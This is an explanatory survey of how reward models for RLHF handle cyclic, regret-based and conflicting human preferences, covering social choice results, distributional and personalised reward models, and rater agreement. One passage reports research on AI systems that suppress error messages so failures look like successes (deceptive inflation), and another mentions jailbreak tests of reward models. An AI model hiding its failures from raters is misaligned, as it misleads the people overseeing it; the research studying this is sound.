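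Newer models can represent cycles because they give each output several numbers and calculate a preference for each pair. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) tested such a general preference model on data built to contain cycles, and *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) explains the model's key property, which is that swapping the two outputs reverses the sign of the result. With two numbers per output, for example, A, B and C can sit at equal distances around a circle, each beating the next one clockwise. But then no output has the highest score, so developers need a different goal for the policy. In the two-in-three example, a policy could write A, B and C equally often, and no other policy would beat it more than half the time.

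### Whether people really choose in cycles

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, described a sensible-looking rule that can produce cyclic preferences. An employer hires the more intelligent of two applicants, but if their IQ scores differ by less than 3 points, she hires the more experienced one. Suppose three applicants have IQs of 100, 102 and 104, and the ones with lower scores have more experience. The employer prefers 100 to 102, and 102 to 104, but 104 to 100. A rater who looks at accuracy first, and at style when the accuracy seems about equal, could have cyclic preferences for the same reason.

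Tversky tested the idea with five gambles. The prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00 in steps of 25 cents, while the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24. Participants saw the chance only as the black part of a disc, which made small differences easy to ignore. He invited 18 students to a trial session and kept the eight who showed signs of the expected pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each made every comparison 20 times. One student chose each gamble over the one with the next smaller prize between 75% and 85% of the time, yet chose the $4.00 gamble over the $5.00 gamble 85% of the time. Six of the eight students made choices that contained cycles, although the students were almost certain that their preferences were transitive.

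In another experiment, 15 students, selected from 36, chose between college applicants. Their choices formed a cycle in about 31% of the sets of three applicants, compared with the 20% expected from transitive preferences with random mistakes. Tversky was testing whether reliable cycles could occur at all and made no claim about how common they are.

In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober questioned whether even this evidence shows cyclic preferences. They describe a professor who always meets her student at whichever of three places, A, B or C, is nearest. She teaches in a different building on each of three days, so her ranking is ABC one day, BCA the next and CAB on the third. Over many weeks, she chooses A over B, B over C and C over A two-thirds of the time each, as in the example above, although her ranking is transitive every day.

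Such changes of ranking can explain a person's choices only if the rate of choosing A over B, plus the rate of choosing B over C, minus the rate of choosing A over C, is at most 1. The professor's choices give exactly 1. Regenwetter and colleagues applied this limit to Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies, and concluded that violations were no more frequent than chance would produce. They also cite a 1985 reanalysis by Iverson and Falmagne, which corrected Tversky's test and found only one of his violations statistically significant.

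*Predictably intransitive preferences* (Butler and Pogrebna, 2016) reports evidence on the other side, from an experiment with lotteries that share a property with some sets of dice. If one die shows 2, 4 and 9, another 1, 6 and 8, and a third 3, 5 and 7, with each number on two faces, then each die beats the next with probability 5/9, and the last beats the first with the same probability. In the experiment, cycles could be the most common pattern of choice, even after Butler and Pogrebna considered transitive explanations with random variation.

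A changing ranking and a cyclic one cause the same problem for a reward model, because no set of scores fits the pooled choices, but the remedies differ. If the rater's ranking depends on her situation, developers could describe the situation in the prompt and get valid scores for each situation. It is still unclear how much cycles matter in judgements of AI outputs. Xing analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare the answers of two language models, and attributed 4.2% of the variation in log odds to cycles, compared with an average of 2.5% from chance alone. The difference is statistically significant but small, and the votes came from many people, whose disagreements can create cycles even if no individual's preferences are cyclic.

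### Wrong assumptions about how the rater judges

A reward model can also go wrong when raters judge something other than what the formula assumes. Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters compare the total reward earned in each video clip. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proposes that people instead judge by regret, meaning how far the actions in a clip fall short of the best possible ones.

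A robot is five steps from its goal and loses one point for every step it takes. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips total −2, so the usual assumption predicts a 50% chance of choosing either. The robot that moved closer can still finish in five steps, the best possible result, so its regret is 0. The robot that moved away needs seven more steps, making nine in total, four more than the best possible, so its regret is 4. With these regrets, the logistic formula gives a 98% chance that the rater prefers the clip of the robot moving closer, which seems much more realistic.

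In the paper's experiments, the regret model described human choices better and produced reward functions that led to better behaviour, but the researchers left tests with deep neural networks to later work. A follow-up, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), examines what happens when developers keep the usual assumption but raters judge by regret. The reward model then learns how good each action is compared with the best available one. This might help explain why the reward models trained by Christiano and colleagues rewarded behaviour that usually comes just before success.

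For a complete answer to a single prompt, the distinction disappears. An answer's regret is the utility of the best possible answer minus its own utility, and the best answer's utility cancels when the formula compares two answers. The distinction matters again when a rater sees only part of a longer task, such as the first few steps of an AI system editing software.

A rater may also not see everything the system did. Suppose an AI system installs a program and shows her only a log. If the system suppresses error messages, a failed installation may produce the same log as a successful one. She will choose between those two logs at random, however often she repeats the comparison, and she will prefer the clean log to an honest report of failure. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) proves that RLHF in this situation favours the policy that looks best to the rater. If that policy is not actually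 the best, it has at least one of two faults: it makes its results look better than they are (deceptive inflation), or it sacrifices real quality to make a better impression (overjustification). Developers can sometimes avoid these faults by modelling what the rater could see.

### When a correct ranking is enough

Some uses of a reward model require much weaker assumptions than the Bradley-Terry formula makes. If a policy writes 25 summaries and developers keep the one with the highest score, any scores that put the summaries in the right order will select the same one. Sun and colleagues therefore argue that a reward model only has to rank outputs correctly. They still assume that each output has a fixed true utility and that the rater picks the better output more often when the difference in utility is larger, but the exact relationship between the difference and the rater's accuracy no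 longer matters. They also propose a simpler method in which a classifier takes one output at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison.

This argument resolves the worry about logistic and normal distributions. It doesn't help with a cycle, which has no correct order, or a fault the rater can't see. It also fails when larger differences are not easier to judge. In the example with the wrong order, A wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 64%, so the simpler classifier would also rank B first. A method that counted only correctly predicted choices would rank A first.

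Training under a KL penalty depends on the size of the gaps between scores as well as their order. Doubling both scores in the beach-date example keeps their order, but with β at 1 the best policy would then write summary A about 20 times as often as summary B, up from 4.5 times.

Ranking the outputs for each prompt also doesn't show how to weigh gains on some prompts against losses on others. When Whitfill and Slocum trained a policy with DPO and tracked 100 test comparisons, the loss on 27% of them ended up higher than at the start, even though the overall loss fell. In their main example, one policy corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100, and another slightly improves the style of two other answers, worth 0.2 each. The second policy wins on two of the three prompts but is far worse overall. They prove that no training method that learns only which output won can always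 find the policy a developer would most prefer.

One proposal is to ask raters how much they would pay to get the better output. Five raters did this for more than 25,000 pairs, and reported that it took them 6% to 10% longer than just choosing the better output. They said they would pay a lot for a full answer about data structures over an output that contained only a spreadsheet error, but little for a slightly more formal explanation of the term "nuclear family". A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices. This comparison favours the first model, because it was trained on the same kind of figure it had to predict, and the raters never actually paid. Still, the result suggests that people can report the strength of their preferences with some consistency.

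### Preferences, reasons and welfare

All these results assume that a person's preferences are the right target for a reward model. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) rejects this assumption and criticises what it calls the preferentist approach, which holds, among other things, that an AI system is aligned with a person if it satisfies that person's preferences as far as possible. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) identifies a related assumption in current methods, that preferences adequately represent human values.

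A comparison doesn't record why the rater made the choice. A rater might pick a summary because it is accurate or because it is short, and these reasons would lead to opposite choices if the next accurate summary were long. The output a person prefers is also not always the one that helps them most. The man with the beach date might prefer a summary that hides how nervous he is, although a franker one would get him more useful advice.

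Some values may also be impossible to rank against each other. Someone might be unable to say whether an honest answer or a comforting one is better. If the two were exactly equal in value, a tiny improvement to the honest answer would make it the better one, but often the person still can't say which is better. A single score can't represent this, since any two numbers are either equal or in a definite order. Raters who must pick one output can't report the difficulty either. Regenwetter and colleagues make a similar criticism of experiments on gambles, where forced choices make every participant appear to have a definite preference between every pair.

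The best answer is to treat comparisons as evidence about quality and drop the claim that preferences define it. Stiennon and colleagues gave raters a written criterion for a good summary, so each comparison was a judgement about that criterion rather than an expression of the rater's own taste. Developers could likewise write a criterion about honesty or a user's long-term interests. Any other account of what AI systems should do also needs someone to judge whether a particular output complies with it. There is also a case for staying close to what people choose, because a system that overrides their choices for their own good relies on a theory of welfare they may not accept.

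This answer works only if raters can recognise responses that meet the criterion, and it leaves open who should write the criterion. Critics of preference matching disagree about that. *Position* (2026) argues that even coherent preferences often harm society, and that letting everyone affected negotiate the standards is risky because the negotiators may hold harmful values themselves. It advocates a minimum standard that no preference can override. A reward model could learn to apply such a standard from comparisons, but the comparisons could not show whether the standard was right.

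## What one score represents when people differ: results from social choice theory

Developers nearly always train a reward model on comparisons from many raters, and the model receives no information about who made which choice. When raters disagree, one score has to represent all of them. Social choice theory studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, usually in elections, and several of its results apply directly to reward models.

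*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity. The paper gives the example of an imagined chatbot that helps students apply to college and learns from its customers' comparisons. Most customers have high incomes and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The low-income minority badly needs that information, but a reward model trained on the pooled comparisons gives higher scores to answers that omit it.

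### Scores follow the share of wins

Training stops changing an output's score once the model predicts as many wins for that output as it really had. If every pair appears equally often, an output with a higher score has more predicted wins, because it has a better predicted chance against every opponent. It therefore has more actual wins too, so the reward model ranks outputs by their share of wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this assuming unlimited comparisons and a network that can give each output any score. Ranking by share of wins explains the wrong order in Xing's example, where B won a larger share of its comparisons than A.

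In social choice theory, this share is the Borda count. A voter in a Borda election gives each candidate one point for every rival she ranks lower. The points don't depend on how much lower the rivals are, so a student who urgently needs the grant information adds no more to its count than one who ranks it first by a small margin. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this can also be an advantage, because a system that caters to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

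The Borda ranking matches the ranking by average utility if disagreement adds the same kind of random variation to every output. The two rankings can differ when people disagree much more about some outputs than about others.

### Two groups and two outputs

Suppose 60% of people value output A at 0.6 and output B at 0.5, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 1. B has a much higher average utility than A (0.70 versus 0.36), although most people slightly prefer A.

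Suppose each person chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, but with β(u(A) − u(B)) in place of the gap between scores, where u(A) and u(B) are that person's utilities and β measures how reliably people pick the output they prefer. (This β is unrelated to the one that sets the strength of the KL penalty.) At β = 50, the majority's utility difference of 0.1 becomes 5, so they pick A 99.3% of the time, while the minority practically never does. A wins 59.6% of all comparisons and gets the higher score. At β = 10, the majority picks A only 73% of the time, so A wins only 44% of comparisons and B gets the higher score. A scores higher when β is above about 16, and B scores higher when it is below that.

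The extra randomness helps for the same reason as with a single rater. Raters make more mistakes when their preference is weak, so the mistakes carry some information about its strength. Without mistakes, a majority that valued A at 1 and B at 0 would make the same choices as the majority in the example, even though A would then have the higher average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from such error-free choices.

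If the chance of choosing A rose linearly with the difference in utility, A's share of wins would depend only on the average difference, and the Borda ranking would always be right. But the logistic curve is nearly straight only for small differences and flattens for large ones.

| β | Shift from 50% for a difference of 0.1 | Shift from 50% for a difference of 1 | A's share of wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
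| 1 | 2.5 points | 23.1 points | 42.3% |
| 10 | 23.1 points | 50.0 points | 43.9% |
| 50 | 49.3 points | 50.0 points | 59.6% |

At β = 1, a difference ten times as large as another has about nine times the effect, but at β = 50 the two have almost the same effect, and the comparisons amount to a majority vote. This reasoning fails when a difference is large but hard to notice, as in Xing's example of a subtle factual error.

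### Which outputs the raters saw

An output's share of wins also depends on its opponents. Suppose there is a third output, C, which the majority values at 0.2 and the minority at 0.5, and β is still 50. Everyone prefers B to C, the majority prefers A to C, and the minority prefers C to A. If all pairs appear equally often, A wins about 60% of its comparisons and B about 70%, so B now gets the highest score, even though nobody's opinion of A or B has changed. If developers draw both outputs of each pair at random, B overtakes A once C makes up more than about 19% of the draws.

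In this case the change happens to favour the output with the higher average utility. But developers usually sample outputs from the starting policy, so the kinds of text that policy tends to write affect how the reward model ranks other outputs. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) describes a score as an implicit comparison with the outputs the reward model was trained on.

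Borda voting also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the majority in the example claimed to prefer C to B, B's share of wins would fall from 70% to 40%, and A would get the highest score. Hired raters following written instructions have little to gain from misreporting, but customers whose feedback trains a product might gain more.

### Measuring the loss in average utility

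Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study how much average utility a training method can lose because it uses only people's choices as data. They divide the highest average utility that any permitted policy could achieve by the average utility of the policy the method produces. The method's distortion is the largest value of this ratio across all possible populations. In the example with two outputs, a policy that always writes A has a ratio of 0.70/0.36, or about 1.9.

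The analysis assumes utilities between 0 and 1, a single prompt, unlimited comparisons, and people who choose by the Bradley-Terry formula with their own utilities. It also treats one person's utility as comparable with another's. Under these assumptions, no method that gets one comparison from each person can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

which is close to β/2 unless β is small. To get a realistic β, Gölz and colleagues suppose that a person picks the worst possible output over the best possible one 1% of the time. This gives a β of about 4.6 and a distortion of 2.34, so the best method can guarantee 43% of the achievable average utility.

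Some loss is unavoidable because pooled comparisons can fail to reveal which output has the highest average utility. In one example, β = 4.6 and 2.3% of people value one special output at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining 97.7% value the special output at 0 and every other output at 0.01. The minority nearly always picks the special output, while the majority picks against it very slightly more often than not. These effects cancel, so every output wins exactly half of its comparisons. The special output has an average utility of 0.023, which is 2.34 times the 0.0098 average of each other output. But the pooled choices don't distinguish it, and with many outputs a guess is unlikely to find it. A method that used data on which comparisons came from the same person might find it.

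Nash learning from human feedback, a method from Munos and colleagues, trains the policy in a game between two policies.

| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RLHF and DPO | At least about β for large β, at most about β²/4 | Can grow exponentially with β, or without any bound |
| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |

Without a KL limit, RLHF moves all of the policy's probability to the output with the highest Borda count. At β = 4.6, its distortion is between 2.34 and 5.5. This is a finite loss, whereas Borda voting has infinite distortion in the older theory, which assumes people choose without errors.

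### How a KL limit can make things much worse

Gölz and colleagues model the KL penalty as a fixed limit on how far the policy may move from the starting policy, and show that the two are equivalent. Their exponential result comes from a population choosing among three outputs. In one version, with β = 10, nearly everyone values C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0, but one person in 5,000 values B at 1 and the other two at 0. Both A and B almost always lose to C, but B loses slightly less often because its few supporters reliably choose it. If C appears in the comparisons at least 22,000 times as often as A or B, the rare wins of A and B against C determine their order, and the reward model scores B above A.

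This does no harm while the policy can freely write C. But if the starting policy almost never writes C and the KL limit prevents a large change, the policy can only shift between A and B, and it moves towards B. The average utility is 0.1 for A and 0.0002 for B, a ratio of about 500. If developers can also make the choice of one output in a pair depend on the other, for instance by showing A mostly with one particular alternative, the distortion has no upper bound at any β.

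Few training runs are likely to resemble this example, which needs comparisons full of an output that the starting policy hardly ever writes. Developers usually collect comparisons on outputs from the starting policy and similar systems. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion is when comparisons come from exactly the starting policy. Their analysis also treats each prompt separately, so it doesn't cover errors that arise when a network applies what it learned from one prompt to another. The bounds describe distortion that the comparisons can't rule out, and nobody has measured a deployed chatbot's distortion this way.

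Linked sampling happens on public leaderboards. Chatbot Arena ranks language models with the same Bradley-Terry fit and shows new and highly ranked models more often than others. Gölz and colleagues therefore warn that its top model may not be the most useful on average.

### Nash learning

Nash learning replaces the reward model with a preference model, a network that takes two outputs as input and predicts the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. Because it takes both outputs as input, in principle its prediction for outputs A and B doesn't depend on how often a third output, C, appeared in training.

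Developers then train the policy in a game against an opponent. Each writes an output, and the preference model's prediction is the policy's reward. In one version, the opponent is a mixture of the current policy and the starting policy. The goal is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, which is called a Nash equilibrium in game theory and a maximal lottery in voting theory.

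Munos and colleagues illustrate the difference with three outputs and three types of people, each with one firm preference and otherwise indifferent. Of these people, 30% prefer the second output to the first, 35% prefer the first to the third, and 35% prefer the third to the second. A reward model gives the first output a slightly higher score than the others, so a policy trained only to raise the score always produces that one. The Nash policy produces the first and second outputs 35% of the time each and the third 30% of the time. A KL penalty reduces this contrast, since nearly equal scores don't change the starting probabilities much unless the penalty is weak.

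The guarantee of about β/2 holds because the Nash policy wins at least half the time against every permitted opponent, including the policy with the highest average utility. If that policy were far better for people on average, it would win more than half of the comparisons, even though the logistic curve shrinks the effect of large differences. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that the guarantee still holds with a KL penalty if the benchmark is the best policy no further from the starting policy than the trained one. This benchmark is lenient because, as Gölz and colleagues note, a method that never changed the starting policy would get a perfect distortion of 1.

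A method with a better worst case can still do worse in some cases. In the example with A, B and C at β = 50, majorities prefer A to each of the others, so the Nash policy always writes A and achieves an average utility of 0.36. The reward model trained on equally frequent pairs would lead to B, with an average utility of 0.70.

The experimental evidence is limited. On a summarisation task, a model trained with one version of Nash learning won 59.8% of comparisons against a model trained by RLHF, according to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026). PaLM 2, a Google language model, judged the comparisons, so the result doesn't show whether a varied group of people would be better off with Nash learning.

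Nash learning also has drawbacks. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that when no output is preferred by a majority over each of the others, the policy has to randomise, so two people who ask the same question may get different answers by chance. Nash learning's guarantee also covers only the population as a whole, so a subgroup can still do badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) looks for a guarantee that holds for several overlapping groups at once. Training a separate policy for every combination of group memberships could provide this, but ten groups could require up to 1,024 policies, each trained on only a small part of the data.

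### Choosing a voting rule openly

Developers who fit a Bradley-Terry model to pooled comparisons are using a voting rule, even if unintentionally. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) proposes making the choice of rule explicit. It constructs alternative training losses whose best solutions correspond to other classical voting rules, so a developer can change the rule by changing the loss. There is a trade-off between a rule's formal guarantees and how stably a network trains on the corresponding loss.

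Copeland's rule, for example, counts how many other outputs each output beats by majority. Showing C more often wouldn't change those majorities. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) finds that Copeland's rule comes close to the best distortion possible for a rule that doesn't randomise. In the example at β = 50, Copeland's rule would still select A, as Nash learning does.

Under another rule, random dictatorship, the policy follows the preferences of one person drawn at random. In the example, the policy would write A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, for an average utility of about 0.50. Nobody gains by lying about their preferences under this rule, and *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses it as its main example of a rule with this property.

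Stronger assumptions about people can help as well. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) assumes that a person's utility is a weighted sum of an output's features, and uses a measure of distortion that doesn't change when duplicates of an output are added. How well this works depends on how fully the chosen features cover what people care about.

Arrow's impossibility theorem, the best-known result in this field, shows that no rule for combining rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions at once. The theorem doesn't carry over exactly to reward models, which fit numbers to random choices, but which rule to use still depends on what a developer values. In the example, a developer who wants the highest average utility should select B, and one who favors majority rule should select A.

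### Reward models that predict a range

A small gap between two scores can mean that everyone finds the outputs about equally good, or that two large groups strongly disagree about which is better. Siththaranjan and colleagues train reward models that distinguish these cases by predicting a distribution of scores for each output. One version predicts a mean and a variance, and another predicts a probability for each of several fixed score levels.

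They tested the idea on a public dataset from Anthropic in which raters had judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The reward model's input didn't include the criterion, so the criterion was hidden context. They then gave the model jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot give a harmful answer, and counted how often it scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

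| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with raters about helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Score levels, both, using the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Score levels, both, using a very low estimate | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from scoring each output by the bottom 1% of its predicted range, which penalises answers that are good by one criterion and terrible by the other. Predicting a distribution did not help by itself. The models also detected the hidden context. The text of the answers could explain 0.89 and 0.77 of the variation in scores for the mean-and-variance models trained on a single criterion, but only 0.53 for the one trained on both. The team tested only the reward models' judgements and did not train a chatbot on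 them. Scoring by the bottom of the range also gives a lot of power to whoever dislikes an answer most, so a bland answer could beat one that most people find far more useful.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that comparisons alone can't determine both values in the version that predicts a mean and a variance. If two outputs' means differ by 1 and each has a standard deviation of 1, the model predicts that 76% of choices will favour the better one. Doubling the means and standard deviations gives the same 76%, so the data can't show whether people disagree a little or a lot in absolute terms.

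Their remedy is to add two rough labels for each output, one for whether it clears a low bar and one for whether it clears a high bar. Suppose the bars are at 0 and 1, and an output clears the low bar 84% of the time and the high bar 50% of the time. In a normal distribution, this means the low bar is about one standard deviation below the mean and the high bar is at the mean, so the mean and the standard deviation are both about 1.

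Fang and colleagues trained models on four datasets in which several judges had voted on each pair. A standard reward model trained on one of these datasets, MultiPref, got 71.7% of the comparisons right on the RewardBench test set. The plain mean-and-variance model got 73.2%, and the versions with added labels got between 78.4% and 82.1%. The results were weaker on a second test set, PPE-P, where one of the versions with added labels got 58.2%, below the standard model's 59.3%. When they trained policies against these models, the plain mean-and-variance version soon led to worse outputs, while the versions with added labels stayed stable.

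The extra labels came from another reward model or from language models acting as judges, and a further reward model assessed the trained policies. Some of the improvement may therefore come from information about good answers that was already in those models. Asking people for the labels would give better evidence about human disagreement, but they would have to make another judgement for every output.

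### Personal and group reward models

Developers could also train a separate reward model for each person or group. In the example with two outputs, giving A to the majority and B to the minority raises average utility to 0.76, compared with 0.70 for giving everyone B. But the system has to identify each person's group, and if it misidentifies more than about 13% of the people in each group, giving everyone B is better on average.

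Early research often treated differences between raters as noise. In *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, Xue, An and colleagues (2023) simulated 100 raters who varied in carelessness and short-sightedness but all judged by the same true reward. Their method aims to recover that reward, so it can't help when people want different things.

In *Everyone Deserves a Reward* (2023), Cheng, Xie and colleagues trained separate reward models for academia, business, entertainment, and literature and art. Few comparisons exist for any particular group, so they first trained a general reward model and then adapted it to each domain. Adaptation could damage the model's general judgement, and they limited this damage by using more general data and training the model to imitate preferred answers as well. ChatGPT wrote all the domain answers while playing an expert in each field, and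 the team assumed that people in a field would prefer the answer written as an expert in that field. The experiment therefore shows that a reward model can learn four styles, but not that it can learn what academics or business people want.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) describes several newer methods that can adapt to individuals. A system can learn a short list of numbers that represents each user, add a small set of adjustable weights per user, or split the reward into a shared part and a personal part. It can also put a user's stated preferences and past conversations into the prompt, which needs no training but is limited by the length of text the model can process. Gârbacea cites improvements of 15% to 30% over models without personalisation on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised language tasks.

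The practical objection is that separate models for billions of users would cost too much and that most users provide little data. Gârbacea replies that existing software can run thousands of small personal add-ons on a single graphics processor, and that some methods need only a few examples per user, though she accepts that new users remain a problem. Another objection is that preferences change with mood and situation. She would treat stable preferences, such as a liking for short explanations, differently from temporary ones, such as those caused by being in a hurry. That seems reasonable for style, but a system can't easily tell from a few choices whether a preference is stable or temporary.

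The objections about harm are more serious. A system that can predict which arguments will persuade a user could manipulate them, and it could infer political views or health conditions from seemingly harmless preferences. It might also reinforce what people already believe, or satisfy their current tastes so well that they have little reason to reconsider them. Gârbacea argues that training on pooled preferences also influences people, by making everyone's answers more alike. This is a fair point against treating the pooled approach as neutral, but it doesn't make individual manipulation less dangerous.

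She proposes "bounded personalization", in which tone, length, format and technical level may vary from user to user, value-laden topics need safeguards, and factual accuracy and protection from harm stay the same for everyone. Regulators could still audit the shared part. Developers would still need a common reward for questions that need the same answer for every user, such as what counts as harmful, and people disagree about many of these questions.

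## How often raters agree with one another, and why they differ

Developers can measure how often people disagree by giving the same outputs to several raters. They usually report the agreement rate, the share of cases in which two raters choose the same output. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues had raters pick the best of four outputs, which were either positive continuations of a story or summaries of a Reddit post. Later projects mostly had raters compare pairs, including Stiennon and colleagues' work on summaries, Ouyang and colleagues' work on InstructGPT, and Bai, Jones and colleagues' work on a chatbot built at Anthropic, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022).

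Two people guessing at random will agree 25% of the time when there are four options and 50% of the time when there are two. The last column of the table corrects for this by rescaling each agreement rate so that 0% means no better than guessing and 100% means full agreement.

| Year | Task | Judges | Options | Agreement | Corrected for chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | Story continuations | Two raters | 4 | 38% | 17% |
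| 2019 | Story continuations | Two researchers | 4 | 62% | 49% |
| 2019 | Reddit summaries | Two raters | 4 | 46% | 28% |
| 2019 | Reddit summaries | Two researchers | 4 | 61% | 48% |
| 2020 | Reddit summaries | Two raters | 2 | 72% | 44% |
| 2020 | Reddit summaries | Two researchers | 2 | 73% | 46% |
| 2020 | Reddit summaries | Rater and researcher | 2 | 77% | 54% |
| 2022 | InstructGPT requests | Two raters who produced training data | 2 | 73% | 45% |
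| 2022 | InstructGPT requests | Two raters who produced none | 2 | 77% | 55% |
| 2022 | Conversations with Anthropic's chatbot | Rater and researcher | 2 | 63% | 26% |

(The main text of the 2019 paper describes 38% and 46% as agreement between a researcher and a rater. The table follows the paper's appendix, which gives them as agreement between raters.)

Agreement rates depend heavily on which outputs people compare. In the 2020 project, raters' agreement with researchers ranged from about 65%, when the least proficient raters compared two summaries from the same trained policy, to about 85%, when the best raters compared an easy pair. Two researchers agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs and 80% on the easiest. When they discussed the comparisons, they agreed about 95% of the time. So some of the original disagreement must have come from things people can settle by talking,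 such as an overlooked sentence or a different reading of the criterion, although people also give way to colleagues.

Agreement also depends on how raters are instructed and supervised. Stiennon and colleagues trained their raters on shared examples, explained the researchers' choices to them and dismissed the worst performers. Bai and colleagues mostly let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and selected them by the quality of their writing, without checking whether their choices matched anyone else's. Bai and colleagues called the resulting 63% agreement poor, but suspected that the 320 comparisons behind it were unusually hard. They did not expect raters to check facts, and found that raters often preferred responses with web links that didn't work.

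More recent datasets also show a lot of disagreement. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) had 468 Prolific workers rate 900 chatbot responses, with about five people rating each one. Agreement between one person and the average of the others was 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This figure isn't directly comparable with those in the table because the workers rated single responses. OpenAI's o3 model reached 0.58 against the human average, but averages vary less than individual ratings, and a judge that applies one set of instructions consistently will match them more easily than a single person does.

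### What 72% agreement means

An agreement rate of 72% sounds as if raters are wrong 28% of the time. Suppose that every comparison has one right answer, and that each judge finds it with probability p, independently of the other. Two judges agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.72

which gives p = 0.83. Each judge is then wrong only 17% of the time, but two judges who are each wrong that often disagree in 28% of cases.

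Rater error limits how accurate a reward model can appear. A model that always picked the right answer would match a single rater's choice only 83% of the time, because the rater is wrong the other 17%. The InstructGPT reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by the raters who had supplied their training data. Those raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so the models did about as well as another rater would have, though the realistic ceiling for their accuracy was around 84%.

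The same assumptions predict what happens when several raters vote. A majority of three is right if at least two of them are, which has a probability of

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.92

The majority then agrees with another such judge 78% of the time (0.92 × 0.83 when both are right, plus 0.08 × 0.17 when both are wrong). Five raters would raise this to 81%, and no number of raters could raise it above 83%. Stiennon and colleagues tried this on the comparisons that enough raters had judged. Taking the most common choice of three raters increased agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, close to the predicted 78%.

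### Why the calculation can't identify errors

The close match is weak evidence that raters make random errors, because raters who make no errors can produce the same figures. Suppose everyone prefers the same summary in one of every eight comparisons. In the other seven, 80% prefer one summary and 20% prefer the other, and no one chooses by mistake. Two people then agree 72% of the time, and a majority of three agrees with a fourth person 77% of the time.

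Collecting more votes brings the data closer to the right answer if raters disagree because of random errors, but if a fifth of people want something else, it only removes their preference more reliably. Asking the same rater again can help distinguish a mistake from a settled view, but most projects collect each rater's choice only once.

The calculation also assumes that judges err independently, but raters who share a habit will agree even when they are all wrong. This may have happened in the 2019 summarisation experiment. According to the paper's appendix, two raters agreed 46% of the time and two researchers 61%, while a rater and a researcher agreed only 38% of the time. If their errors had been independent and the right answers the same, a rater and a researcher should have agreed about 52% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that some raters looked mainly for copied sentences,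 a quick way to be sure that a summary is accurate. The trained policies did learn to copy whole sentences, and raters preferred the results even to summaries written by people.

On the story task, the same calculation predicts 47% agreement between a rater and a researcher, and the appendix reports 44%, so independent errors are plausible there. If the figures in the main text are correct instead, the prediction fits the summaries but not the stories. Either way, agreement between raters shows only how consistent they are, so checking whether they are right requires an outside standard.

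### Ten sources of disagreement

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines why raters differ, using individual raters' choices from two datasets built mainly from real users' requests. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses, with four raters per pair. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, with three to five raters who scored each response separately for helpfulness. The paper counts a pair as contested if raters preferred different responses and at least one had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were contested. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one rater thought the first response was significantly better and at least one thought the second was.

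They developed their list of causes from 100 contested pairs per dataset, and three of them then classified 50 new pairs from each dataset. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task | The request has several reasonable readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
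| Style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Refusing for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Refusing because the system can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, but in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False, broken or otherwise faulty output | 14% | 24% |

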